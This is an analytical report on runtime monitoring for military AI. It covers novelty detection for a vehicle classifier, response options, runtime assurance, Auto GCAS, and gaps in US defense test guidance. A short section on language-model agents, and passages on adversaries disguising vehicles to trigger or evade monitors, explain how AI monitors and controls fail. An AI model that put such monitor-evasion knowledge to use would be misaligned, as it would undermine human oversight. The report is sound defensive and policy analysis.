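These demonstrations used real machines, unlike most of the benchmarks, but DARPA's account gives no detection or false flag rates. A blocked camera is also one of the easier things to notice. In Krumpl's benchmark, GRAM caught almost 98% of simulated camera faults and corrupted images at a 1% false flag rate. DARPA deferred better coverage of hazards and robustness to environmental changes, which would include snow, to the second phase.

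SAIL-ON, the programme discussed earlier for its delay measure and Monopoly games, ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten teams built systems and six evaluated them. The evaluators measured detection, delay and false alarms, and compared each system's performance after a change with that of an ordinary system. By the end, every system had to handle eight types of novelty, from new objects to new goals, in three domains and a separate military one.

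The main lesson is that a system could cope with a change without noticing it, as the Monopoly results suggested, which complicates the case for monitors. Identifying the type of novelty did not help systems adapt much. But coping without noticing is less reassuring in a weapon than in a game, because the operator gets no warning before the system meets a change it can't handle. Holder and colleagues also found that systems that only interpret images need outside feedback to adapt, such as correct labels for the new images, while game-playing systems learn from the results of their own moves. The vehicle classifier belongs in the first group, so someone would have to supply that feedback before it could learn to recognise a snow groomer.

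SAIL-ON led to research papers, including several in a 2025 special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. *SAIL-ON*, a project summary from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes the programme's aims but is not a test requirement.

### Whether a detector could meet the sample requirement

Part (a) of the sample requirement, familiar vehicles on snowy ground, is probably achievable. The contractor knows which condition to detect, so it can collect images of snow and train a separate classifier to tell snow from bare ground. A check of position and date could support the classifier. It would miss unseasonal snow in the desert, but would raise hardly any false flags there in summer.

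Part (b), detecting unfamiliar tracked vehicles on desert ground, is much harder. The requirement is 95% detection with fewer than 1 false flag in 10,000 encounters. The best detector in Krumpl's benchmark detected 45% of unfamiliar foods, with a false flag rate 100 times higher. Results for food may not carry over to vehicles, and a detector tuned to one sensor over one desert might do better, but none of these benchmarks suggests that a general-purpose detector would come close to meeting the requirement.

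The requirement applies to each encounter, and the monitor sees several images of the vehicle in each one. If it had a 45% chance of flagging each image, independent of the others, it would flag at least one of ten images 99.7% of the time. But images of the same groomer share the features that make it look like a truck, so a monitor that misses the first will often miss the rest. Treating a single flag as enough would also increase false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of images of familiar vehicles, up to about 10% of those vehicles would be flagged at least once in ten images.

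The contractor's best chance is to train the monitor on photographs of vehicles such as bulldozers and excavators, labelled "other", and hope that it also flags groomers. Li and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines. So training on bulldozers might help the monitor flag groomers, but probably not an unfamiliar ambulance that looks like a truck.

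In another experiment, training the classifier itself to be unsure about such examples reduced its accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions by more than 10%. A separate monitor would leave the classifier as it is.

A program office that can't get 95% detection at such a low false flag rate could accept a higher rate on the unarmed aircraft. If the aircraft encounters 2,000 familiar vehicles a day, a 1% rate means 20 unnecessary checks, which an analyst could manage. Even at that rate, the published detectors would still miss many of the unfamiliar vehicles that look most like familiar ones, so the contract should state the lower detection rate that the monitor can achieve.

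### Monitoring language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that reads instructions, documents and the output of other software, then takes actions such as searching files or sending messages. Unfamiliar inputs are much harder to identify for such an agent than for the vehicle classifier, whose inputs can be compared with a library of training images. A large language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text that its military users usually can't inspect, and almost any long document it reads is new in its exact wording.

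The problem also appears in a much simpler text system. Li and colleagues tested BART, an older language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was right 96% of the time on familiar data. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar examples flagged fewer than 5% of the examples from one new dataset and fewer than 8% from another. Random flagging at the same rate would have flagged 5%. The first dataset poses the same task with different sentences, though, so it isn't clear that a user would want those examples flagged.

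A more workable approach is to compare inputs with the agent's domain of use instead of its training data. The *Fi-ImageNet-1k* experiments offer some support. They included general models trained to match images with text, which had probably encountered many of the "unfamiliar" objects before. The best model caught 94% of the objects outside the 1,000 categories, at a 5% false flag rate, when Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied their exact names. It caught only 49% when given names that another language model had guessed in advance, which suggests that it could recognise the objects but needed a list of what fell outside its task.

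For an agent that drafts supply orders, developers could instead list the document types it may read, the software it may use, and the items and quantities it may order. A monitor could then flag any document or action outside the list. This is closer to Lin's approach than to novelty detection, because the monitor can check an order against a limit without deciding whether the request behind it was unusual. It would stop an agent that tried to order missiles in place of blankets, but it would not flag a forged request for a permitted number of blankets in the usual format.

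## Deciding what happens when the monitor raises a flag

The two responses to unintended behaviour in the governability principle are disengaging a system and deactivating it. Program offices also have milder options, and a contract can assign a different response to each kind of flag. The table starts with the mildest response.

| Response | On the example aircraft | Safe when | Unsafe when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
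| Warn the operator | A caution appears beside the "truck" label | Someone has the time and means to check | Warnings are so frequent that nobody reads them |
| Withhold the output | The vehicle appears with no label | People can manage without the label | Other software treats a missing label as "nothing there" |
| Hand the decision to a person | The operator identifies the vehicle from raw video | The person can see enough and decide in time | The radio link is down |
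| Switch to a fallback | The aircraft stops selecting targets and circles | Engineers have tested the fallback in those conditions | The fallback relies on the same failed sensor |
| Halt | The aircraft abandons the mission and lands | It has somewhere safe to land | Landing creates a new hazard |
| Shut down | Someone cuts power to the software | Nothing else depends on it | The same computer flies the aircraft |

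A requirement only to "deactivate" doesn't specify what should stop. Cutting power to the classifier on the unarmed aircraft is harmless, because the aircraft flies without it and the analyst still has the video, but if the same computer also runs the autopilot, cutting its power would crash the aircraft. "Disengage" is a more useful word because it can mean taking the AI out of one decision while the rest of the machine keeps working.

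### When stopping is dangerous or impossible

A ground vehicle can usually brake and wait, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the loiter circle as the aircraft's equivalent of stopping. The aircraft can circle only while it has fuel, and circling over hostile territory could make it an easy target.

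Landing automatically takes much more engineering. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) describes a civil emergency system that has to select an airport, communicate with air traffic control and land after the pilot becomes incapacitated. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in real use. It succeeded, but one success is little evidence that such a widely installed fallback is reliable.

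A badly chosen fallback can add a hazard. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone whose camera software fails over a city. If the drone lands immediately, it may come down in a tree or on a road.

Stopping can be dangerous at sea too. In July 2025 a US Navy drone boat stalled during a test off California, and another drone boat hit it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, according to a Reuters report in Dawn (2025). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed and riding over the stalled boat's foredeck. A monitor that cut a boat's engine in traffic would expose it to the same risk of collision.

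Some munitions cannot stop after release, which is one reason the Defense Innovation Board did not demand an off switch that always works. A guided munition might be able to steer towards empty ground or destroy itself, but only if its designers built in that ability and empty ground is within reach.

A ship under missile attack can't safely hold fire, so its fallback might be a simpler rule that doesn't use the classifier, such as firing at anything that approaches above a set speed from a sector where no friendly aircraft should be. The ship could still hit a friendly aircraft that strayed into the sector, so the commander would have to accept that risk beforehand.

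If the radio link is lost, no response can depend on a distant operator, so the aircraft must already have its instructions on board. These could be to start no new attacks, circle for ten minutes in case the link returns, and then fly home. The program office has to decide in advance whether the aircraft should continue or stop when the operator doesn't respond, and the aircraft should stop if it would be attacking an unfamiliar vehicle.

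### A time budget

Suppose the armed aircraft's monitor takes 1.2 seconds to flag a vehicle, which is slightly too slow for the sample requirement's one-second limit. The operator takes 8 seconds to decide what to do, and the radio link adds 0.5 seconds for the warning and the reply together:

$$1.2 + 8 + 0.5 = 9.7 \text{ seconds}$$

If the harm becomes irreversible 6 seconds after the vehicle comes into view, the operator's command arrives 3.7 seconds too late, so the response must be automatic. A faster monitor or link would not change this, because the operator alone takes 8 seconds to decide. To keep the decision with the operator, the program office would have to cut that time to less than 4.3 seconds or find a way to raise the flag earlier.

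An automatic response can start at 1.2 seconds, which leaves 4.8 seconds to carry it out. That is enough time to block a weapon release, but not to complete a turn that takes 5 seconds. The time budget should also use slow cases instead of averages. If the operator takes 8 seconds on average, many decisions will take longer, and the operator may still be dealing with the previous vehicle when the flag arrives.

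The operator can still make the final decision. The aircraft can hold fire automatically after 1.2 seconds, and the operator can lift the hold at 9.7 seconds or later, as in the sample requirement. Some real targets will escape during the wait, which is usually acceptable for an aircraft hunting trucks.

### Runtime assurance

The standard engineering architecture for automatic responses is called runtime assurance, and a published civil standard for unmanned aircraft covers it. A primary controller, which can be a neural network or even a human pilot, does the job and may be too complex to verify. A monitor checks the machine's state and the primary controller's commands. A backup controller, usually simple enough to verify, can keep the machine safe but may not be able to finish the job. A switching rule selects which controller's command reaches the machine.

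*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a switching rule that amounts to this:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } C_S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the primary controller's command, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup's, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that reaches the machine. The safe set $C_S$ contains the states from which the backup can still prevent an accident.

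A machine can be outside the safe set before it crashes. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 30 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. It needs $30^2/(2 \times 6) = 75$ metres to stop. If it is still moving at 30 metres per second when it is 70 metres from the wall, a crash is inevitable, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

If the rule runs ten times a second, the car moves 3 metres between checks. At 80 metres from the wall, its next position would be 77 metres, where it could still stop in time, so the rule allows the driver's command. At 77 metres, its next position would be 74 metres, which is too close. The rule therefore applies the brakes at 77 metres, and the car stops 2 metres from the wall.

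The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so developers can change that controller without repeating the proof. But they have to know when the backup can still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this requirement is what limits the design of a safe switching rule. If snow halves the car's braking power, the car needs 150 metres to stop, and a rule designed for dry road would act much too late. Runtime assurance can therefore fail outside the conditions it was designed for.

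The rule must also specify when the primary controller gets control back. An "unlatched" system returns control as soon as the danger has passed, which may make it switch rapidly between the two controllers. A "latched" system keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as an operator's approval. The armed aircraft's hold on a flagged vehicle is latched.

### The Air Force's ground-collision system

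The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the primary controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses navigation data, a digital terrain map and the aircraft's known performance to predict the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. If that path would come within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It ends the manoeuvre once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

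Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying another aircraft, radioed orders to recover as the student passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At the average rate of descent, those calls spanned about four seconds. The instructor had detected the problem and the radio worked, but the student was unconscious. Auto GCAS began its recovery at about the time of the third call.

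Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of such accidents. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with AFRL and NASA, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved in *Auto GCAS*. An earlier AFRL count, which included a save in July 2020, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, so the totals may differ only because they date from different times. None of them includes needless recoveries or crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Navy has started work on installing the system on its F/A-18 and EA-18G jets, according to AIAA's *U.S. Navy Installing Automatic Ground Control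 Avoidance System for F/A-18s, EA-18s* (2025).

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually, or turn the system off, and the system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that on the F-35A, the system first prompts the pilot and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond.

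In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, to find out when an automatic recovery would annoy them. From this, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain to start a recovery that would clear the ground, an alert pilot would already have acted. The limit mattered because even rare false alarms could make the system useless. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

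### Why the method transfers poorly to unfamiliar images

Engineers can specify where the ground is and calculate whether an aircraft will hit it, but they have no formula for whether an image is unfamiliar. A novelty score is a learned substitute for one, and it does not reliably indicate which labels are wrong.

The timing is different as well. An aircraft in a dive gets steadily closer to the ground, so Auto GCAS can calculate the last safe moment and leave the pilot alone until then, but a snow groomer may look just as unfamiliar in the first image as in the last. No verified backup can name the vehicle correctly either, so the only dependable backup is to give no label. If a simpler classifier worked reliably over snow, the aircraft could use it all the time.

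Sinha and colleagues add that safety filters usually assume accurate knowledge of the machine's state. They simulated an aircraft that taxied along a runway using a network trained on camera images from clear mornings. When rain began after 20 seconds, the network's position estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

In their solution, the controller always keeps the aircraft where a fallback that doesn't need the network can bring it to safety. The developers also calibrate the monitor on trial runs in the new conditions, so that it triggers the fallback when the network's errors become too large for the controller to tolerate. In simulation, this kept the aircraft safe with few false alarms and needed orders of magnitude fewer examples than training the network had. Because the method still needs examples of the new conditions, it could help a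 unit that is about to move north, but not one that meets a vehicle nobody expected.

A gradual response makes false alarms less disruptive. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a taxiing aircraft slows down a little at each flag, returns to normal control when it receives a safe image, and stops only if the flags continue. The extra checks slowed the system from 33 to 25 cycles a second, and the time budget should include this delay.

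Runtime assurance can still control the armed aircraft's weapon. Engineers can write down and verify the rule "Do not release a weapon at a flagged vehicle unless the operator has identified it", even though they can only estimate the novelty detector's error rates from trials. The last safe moment is also clear, because it comes just before release.

The release mechanism should treat a failed monitor as a flag, because a detector that has crashed raises no flags and would otherwise seem to have found nothing unusual. Auto GCAS, by contrast, does not activate if a supporting subsystem has failed, because a recovery based on bad navigation data could fly the jet into the ground. Holding fire is usually safe for an aircraft that hunts vehicles.

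### Who should be able to stop the system

An automatic response is fast and works without a radio link. A person can consider things that no monitor checks, such as wounded people in a correctly labelled truck, and can judge whether stopping would make matters worse. For weapons that can safely hold fire, it is best to let either the operator or the monitor stop an attack but only the operator resume it, so that a monitor error can delay an attack but not start one.

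The main objection is that an adversary could trigger the monitor on purpose. It would not need to know how the classifier works, and might only have to paint odd stripes on its trucks or weld ploughs to the front. Hobbs and colleagues include a larger attack surface among the disadvantages of runtime assurance. The adversary could also tie up the operator, since checking 50 disguised trucks at 8 seconds each would take nearly seven minutes.

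Without the monitor, the same disguise might make the classifier mislabel the trucks, and nobody would get a warning. An adversary could also disguise civilian vehicles to provoke a strike on them, much like the deliberately caused accident that Senator Gallego feared. Such a strike could kill civilians, whereas a provoked hold lets a target escape.

The program office can reduce the damage from flags that an enemy deliberately provokes by limiting what each flag does. A flag should block an attack only on the vehicle that triggered it. If it disabled targeting for the rest of the flight, one truck painted to trigger the monitor could protect a whole convoy. If many flags come from the same road, the aircraft should alert the operator to possible deception.

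Commanders may also want to make the monitor less sensitive when an adversary is exploiting it. Auto GCAS gives pilots a similar choice between a normal mode and one with smaller safety margins for low flying. Under the sample requirement, any change to the threshold requires a new test, so testers would have to approve each setting before the mission.

A ship's defences need a different arrangement, because an adversary that can make them hold fire may be able to sink the ship. The monitor should warn the crew and switch the defences to the simpler firing rule, while leaving the crew able to stop the firing.

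## Checking US defense test guidance for a novelty-detection requirement

None of the eight US defense documents that connect the governability principle to a fielded system requires the system to recognise unfamiliar input while it runs. Two come close to requiring this. A 2025 guidebook describes a component that checks whether each input resembles the training data, but developers may leave it out. A 2024 manual makes monitoring mandatory, but it assigns the monitoring to testers and program managers and sets no detection rate or time limit.

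### What the early policy documents promised

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memo of 26 May 2021 and added six "tenets" for putting them into practice. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes all six. They cover governance, warfighter trust, the acquisition of AI products, requirements, cooperation with industry and allies, and the workforce. Under "warfighter trust", the memo calls for a testing framework that "integrates real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics, and user feedback".

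Real-time monitoring is more specific than anything in the 2020 sentence, but the memo doesn't state what to monitor, so a light showing that the classifier is running would qualify. Confidence metrics wouldn't help over snow either, because the operator already has one in the 83% beside the word "truck".

The tenet on requirements could have had more effect, because it would build responsible AI into "all applicable AI requirements", including the joint performance requirements that senior officers approve. Contractors would then have had to comply, but the tenet contains no technical requirements. The memo's immediate orders concerned only the department's own organisation: set up a working council, write a strategy, plan for AI specialists, and recommend changes to acquisition.

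The strategy followed in June 2022 as the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which sets tasks for the Department of Defense under the six tenets. Hicks had ordered "executable and practical actions" with metrics and timelines, but the metrics measure progress on the department's tasks and can't be used to score a monitor. The Pathway still matters for the armed aircraft, because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with it. Under the directive, the military services are to use "robust AI" in line with the Pathway, so that weapons are "resilient in real-world settings". A resilient classifier would keep labelling vehicles correctly over snow, but the directive does not require a less resilient one to give a warning.

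The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, published guidelines in November 2021 as worksheets for planning, development and deployment. The deployment worksheet has teams check continuously that the task and data inputs are still valid. In principle, that covers the snow flight, because images of snow are not valid inputs for a desert classifier. But the unit wrote the guidelines for its own projects, the team does the checking, and the worksheet sets no rate or deadline.

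### Questions for project teams

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) released its Responsible AI Toolkit, a voluntary online collection of questions and tools, on 14 November 2023. CDAO's announcement, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), calls it a key deliverable of the Pathway. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* arranges the toolkit in six steps, the last of which is "Detect via continuous Monitoring".

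For systems already in use, CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* tells teams to establish procedures for monitoring "sources of drift, changes in operational context", human error and misuse. Teams should then confirm that unintended consequences "can be detected and avoided through these procedures". They should also have procedures for disengaging, deactivating or rolling back a system that misbehaves.

These items closely follow the governability sentence and come from the office whose chief has to help make the principle testable. They refer to "procedures", which people usually carry out, so a team could comply by having an analyst review a sample of labels every Friday. That might be adequate for the unarmed aircraft, but the armed one could carry out several strikes before the first review.

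On the five-question test, the Toolkit partly answers what to recognise and names some responses, but it sets no rate, time limit or standard of evidence. The project has to supply these. Even for retraining, the Toolkit says only that it should be frequent enough for the model "to remain relevant". The Toolkit also asks whether all requirements have "benchmarks of success and failure". A conscientious team could respond with something like the sample requirement for the vehicle classifier. But a team that set a benchmark of 20% detection would also have answered the question, and the Toolkit would give no grounds for failing the project. The accompanying risk guide doesn't provide grounds either, because CDAO did not intend its questions "to serve as go/no-go criteria".

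### A novelty detector that developers may leave out

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the most precise description of runtime novelty detection. The guidebook, from the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, advises government teams that test systems during development.

The description appears under runtime assurance, the architecture in which a monitor can switch from a complex controller to a simpler backup. The guidebook calls the monitor a "decision module". For each input, the module decides whether to trust the learned model or use the alternative. To do so, it "might consider" these questions:

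- Is the system in a state that was rare or unknown during learning?
- Does the input fall outside the envelope of the training, validation and test data?
- Does the output fall outside the envelope of outputs seen during learning?
- Would a very small change in the input change the output?

The question about inputs is effectively about novelty detection, although it doesn't use that term. A decision module that could answer it reliably would flag the snow as novel, and perhaps the snow groomer too.

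But the guidebook presents runtime assurance as a "common design choice", not a requirement. If a program makes that choice, testers "will need to verify" that the monitor can tell "reliably", while the system runs, whether the learned model is "dependable". They also have to verify that switching is timely, that the backup performs the mission adequately, that the parts do not interact harmfully, and that the whole system works with the available power and cooling. If the backup is a person, testers have to look for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias.

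The standard sets no numerical threshold for "reliably." It is also stricter than it may appear, because "dependable" refers to whether answers are correct, not whether inputs are familiar. Even a perfect novelty detector would miss errors on familiar images.

The arrangement gives program offices a reason to avoid monitors. A program that installs one has extra things to test that a program without one can skip, and the guidebook tells testers to warn developers early about the cost and delay. The program without a monitor still has to show that its classifier behaves acceptably on its own. The guidebook describes the choice as one between "a difficult-to-test system of systems" and "a difficult-to-test stand-alone system".

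It also explains why testing alone may not be enough. Aircraft engineers know from physics that behaviour can change abruptly near the speed of sound, so they test carefully there. No comparable theory predicts where a learned model will fail, and its failures may be scattered throughout the conditions of use instead of lying at the edges. Common test designs sample a limited number of conditions and rely on performance changing smoothly between them, so they tend to overestimate how predictable a learned model is. This is a good argument for checking the system while it runs, but only partly an argument for novelty detection, because the model may also fail on familiar input, such as ordinary desert images.

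Elsewhere in the guidebook, "runtime monitoring" can mean simply recording a model's inputs, outputs and internal behaviour for testers to retrieve later. Such a record would help explain why the aircraft struck a snow groomer, but it would not prevent the strike. A contract that requires "runtime monitoring" should specify whether the monitor has to act during the mission.

### What the operational test manual makes mandatory

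The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has more force because it is an official issuance that the military services and defense agencies must follow. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic use. It applies to AI-enabled systems in general, with a focus on supervised learning, which trains models on labelled examples. The vehicle classifier is such a model, so the manual covers it on both aircraft, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers it only on the armed one.

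Testers need an independent set of test data that the developers never receive, and it has to include what the manual calls "out-of-distribution samples", which are new examples that differ from the training data. If testers put snow in that set, they would discover the classifier's weakness before a unit took the aircraft north. But the samples are meant for "demonstrating robustness", so the test measures whether the classifier still gives the right label, not whether anything detects that the image is unfamiliar. The manual sets no pass mark and does not specify how many of these samples testers need or what kinds, so they could include fog but leave out snow.

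Several other provisions use the word "must":

- The test strategy must include a monitoring plan to identify changes in design or environment that may require more testing.
- The program manager must have a strategy to reduce the risk that data met in operation will harm the model's behaviour.
- Test organisations must support monitoring of the fielded system, "such as automated alert or disengage systems", and ways to return to safer modes.
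- Test organisations must "enable timely detection of data drift".

Together these rules are the closest US test guidance comes to a binding requirement for self-monitoring. A program manager must pay some attention to changes in the environment, but could comply without putting a monitor on the aircraft. Automated alerts are only an example of what testers should support, and the trigger for returning to a safer mode is "problematic performance", which somebody has to notice. The glossary defines neither "timely" nor "data drift".

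The manual also requires test plans to account for conditions that may push a system outside its expected bounds. On a literal reading, testers are to do this by choosing test cases "within the specific performance envelope(s)". Tests chosen that way would reveal little about how the aircraft behaves over snow.

The manual doesn't apply to generative AI, so it doesn't cover the language-model agent that drafts supply orders. The Department of Defense describes generative AI testing as "still in its infancy" and leaves fuller advice to future editions of the guidebook.

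### Why detecting drift is not enough

Both the Toolkit and the manual refer to drift, a change in the data as a whole that testers find by comparing many inputs with the training data. A novelty detector has to evaluate each input on its own, so a system could meet a drift requirement and still attack the snow groomer.

Suppose the aircraft flies over 2,000 familiar vehicles a day in the desert, and its detector flags 1% of them. The detector will raise about 20 flags a day, and on most days the count will fall between 11 and 29. One snow groomer adds at most one flag, so someone who looks only at the daily count couldn't tell that anything unusual had happened.

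The same count could be very informative over snow. If the detector flags 30% of vehicles there, it will flag about three of the first ten. If flags are independent, three or more would occur by chance in the desert in only about one of every 9,000 sets of ten vehicles. Drift detection could therefore detect the change to snow quickly if the aircraft counted the flags, but not if a test office compared the images once a month.

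The CDAO's test and evaluation frameworks, a set of recommendations for testers, address drift by monitoring performance. As the Department of Defense summarises them in its guidebook, testers should measure performance continuously after deployment, and testers and users should set "performance thresholds that trigger intervention". Such thresholds could make a requirement testable, but the frameworks leave the values to each program. Measuring performance also requires knowing the right answers. An analyst can supply them for the unarmed aircraft by checking a sample of labels against the video, but the armed aircraft may never receive them. Unfamiliarity is easier to measure in flight because it requires only a comparison with the training data.

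### Who detects, according to the test guidance

The 2020 sentence left unclear whether the AI system or the department must be able to detect unintended consequences. Two official documents, issued two months apart, have since resolved this in opposite ways. The manual's glossary defines "governable" as "AI capabilities that fulfill their intended functions while possessing the ability to detect" unintended consequences. The department is no longer the subject, so the ability belongs to the AI. Under the guidebook, developers should engineer systems so that "employing forces have the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences", which assigns the ability to people.

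The guidance as a whole favours relying on people over building a monitor. A glossary entry doesn't require anyone to build anything, and the body of the manual has testers evaluate "the user's ability to recognize and react to unexpected" behaviour. The guidebook treats governability as "primarily a human-machine integration testing activity", and the Toolkit relies on procedures. A reviewer who wants a monitor on the aircraft can cite the glossary, but a program office that relies on its operator can cite more of the text.

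If a system relies on its operator to detect problems, though, testers have to show that the operator can do so. According to the guidebook, if a person acts as the runtime monitor, testers will need to measure delays and the timeliness of information. The monitoring has to remain effective when the person is overworked, tired or bored. The armed aircraft would have trouble passing such a test, because its display gives the operator no sign of trouble and, in the earlier time budget, the operator's command came too late. So even a reviewer who accepts that people may do the detecting has grounds to demand an automatic monitor for this aircraft.

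### The documents side by side

| Document | Force | Closest wording to novelty detection | Measure or threshold | Latest sign of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hicks memo, 2021 | Order to officials | "Real-time monitoring" | None | GAO's October 2026 report includes it in the history of the current approach |
| Pathway, 2022 | Tasks for the department; AI in weapons must be consistent with it | Builds on the memo's tenets | For the department's tasks only | The 2025 guidebook cites it |
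| Defense Innovation Unit guidelines, 2021 | Worksheets for the unit's own projects | Continuous checks on task and data | None | Publication in 2021 |
| Responsible AI Toolkit, 2023 | Voluntary | Monitoring of drift and changes in context | Projects set their own benchmarks | The 2024 manual refers testers to it |
| CDAO test frameworks | Recommendations | Monitoring of performance drift | Testers and users set their own thresholds | The 2025 guidebook summarises them |
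| Developmental test guidebook, 2025 | Mostly "might" and "should" | Whether an input is outside the training envelope | None | On the department's website under its newer name |
| Operational test manual, 2024 | "Must", for testers and program managers | Out-of-distribution test samples; detection of data drift | None | In effect since December 2024 |
| MIL-STD-882E, 2012 | Directive 3000.09 requires it for weapons | None; covers hazards in general | Levels of risk, not detection rates | The 2025 guidebook cites it |

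The evidence that these documents are still current is stronger for some than for others. The web page for the Department of War's *DT&E of Software Guidebook* lists the AI guidebook as available, so it was still available after the department's name changed in September 2025. For the manual, the Toolkit and MIL-STD-882E, the latest signs of use are older and do not rule out a newer edition. The rewrite of Directive 3000.09 could also change which of these documents it cites. A program office should check the date on the official copy of each document before writing it into a contract.

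### Whether the testable requirements exist

In January 2023, Directive 3000.09 ordered "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles. None of these eight documents contains them, and the evidence suggests that officials had not published them by February 2025.

Nearly two years after the order, the Department of Defense's operational test manual still listed guidance on "definitions of requirements and testability" for the principles among the chief digital and AI officer's duties. The manual also requires every test strategy to demonstrate alignment with the principles. It refers readers to the Toolkit for specifics, but the Toolkit leaves each project to set its own benchmarks.

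The guidebook provides stronger evidence because the people who wrote it worked for the under secretary who, under the directive, helps formulate the requirements. They wrote that "quantifiable metrics are not well established for these principles" and that expressing the principles as testable quantities "will be challenging". They are unlikely to have written this if their own office had already published the requirements. The Department of Defense developmental test office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, also describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging".

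The requirements could be in a restricted document or a later one. In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) completed a companion guidebook on testing autonomous systems, which has a section on Directive 3000.09. But it too is a guidebook, and advice to testers would not by itself oblige a program to install a monitor.

No single detection rate suits every system, which made the officials' task difficult. But they could have published a template without numbers, such as the five questions, and required each program to fill it in.

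### Whether safety engineering already fills the gap

The best argument that no new requirement is needed starts from MIL-STD-882E, the department's standard for system safety. Engineers who follow it list a system's hazards, rate each one by severity and probability, reduce the worst risks, verify that the reductions work, and have an official accept the remaining risk. The standard also ranks the ways to reduce a risk, with designing out the hazard first, then safety devices, then warnings, and procedures and training last.

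The standard predates modern image classifiers and has no rule on novelty detection. A defender could reply that it doesn't need one, just as it doesn't need a separate rule for every part that might break. "The aircraft attacks a civilian vehicle because nothing like it was in the training data" is a hazard in the top severity category, because people may die. Engineers would have to reduce the risk. Following the standard's ranking of fixes, they would turn to a safety device, such as a monitor that blocks the attack, before adding a line to the operator's handbook. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to follow the standard, so this would be binding for the armed aircraft.

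The Department of Defense supports this argument in its guidebook, where it writes that safety certification needs to verify that programs have dealt with hazards arising from "insufficient coverage or representativeness" of the data. Training only on data from summer desert is an example of insufficient coverage. For autonomous weapons, the senior review also has to establish that gaps in the data don't create an unacceptable risk of unintended engagements.

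The process could even produce a detection rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 unfamiliar vehicles in a winter, a monitor that detected 95% of them missed about 15 that the classifier had labelled as military trucks. No official would knowingly accept 15 possible attacks on the wrong vehicle each winter, so the engineers would have to demand a better monitor, restrict the aircraft, or require an operator to confirm every target.

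The argument mostly succeeds for snow, which is obvious enough that a competent safety team would put it on the list. But the team might then decide that the aircraft will never fly over snow, because its stated use is over desert in summer, and add a sentence to the handbook restricting it to that use. The standard ranks such a procedure as the weakest kind of remedy but does not forbid it. The restriction would fail if a commander who hadn't read the sentence sent the aircraft north. An automatic check on position and date would enforce the same restriction and cost very little, so a reviewer would have good reason to insist on it.

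The snow groomer in the desert is a harder case. A team can't list every strange vehicle, but it can list "unfamiliar vehicle" as a single hazard. To estimate that hazard's probability, it needs to know how many such vehicles the aircraft will meet. If it assumes 10 a winter instead of 1,000, the expected number that get past the monitor falls from 15 to 0.15, which makes the same monitor look a hundred times safer. No test has shown which assumption is right. The guidebook adds that metrics for judging whether the data match the expected operating environment are "generally lacking", so teams will probably have to rely on expert judgment.

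The usual checks on safety-critical software don't solve this either. MIL-STD-882E calls for closer examination of requirements, design and code when software has more control over something dangerous. That can expose a programming error, but the classifier labels a groomer "truck" because of its training data, not a programming error.

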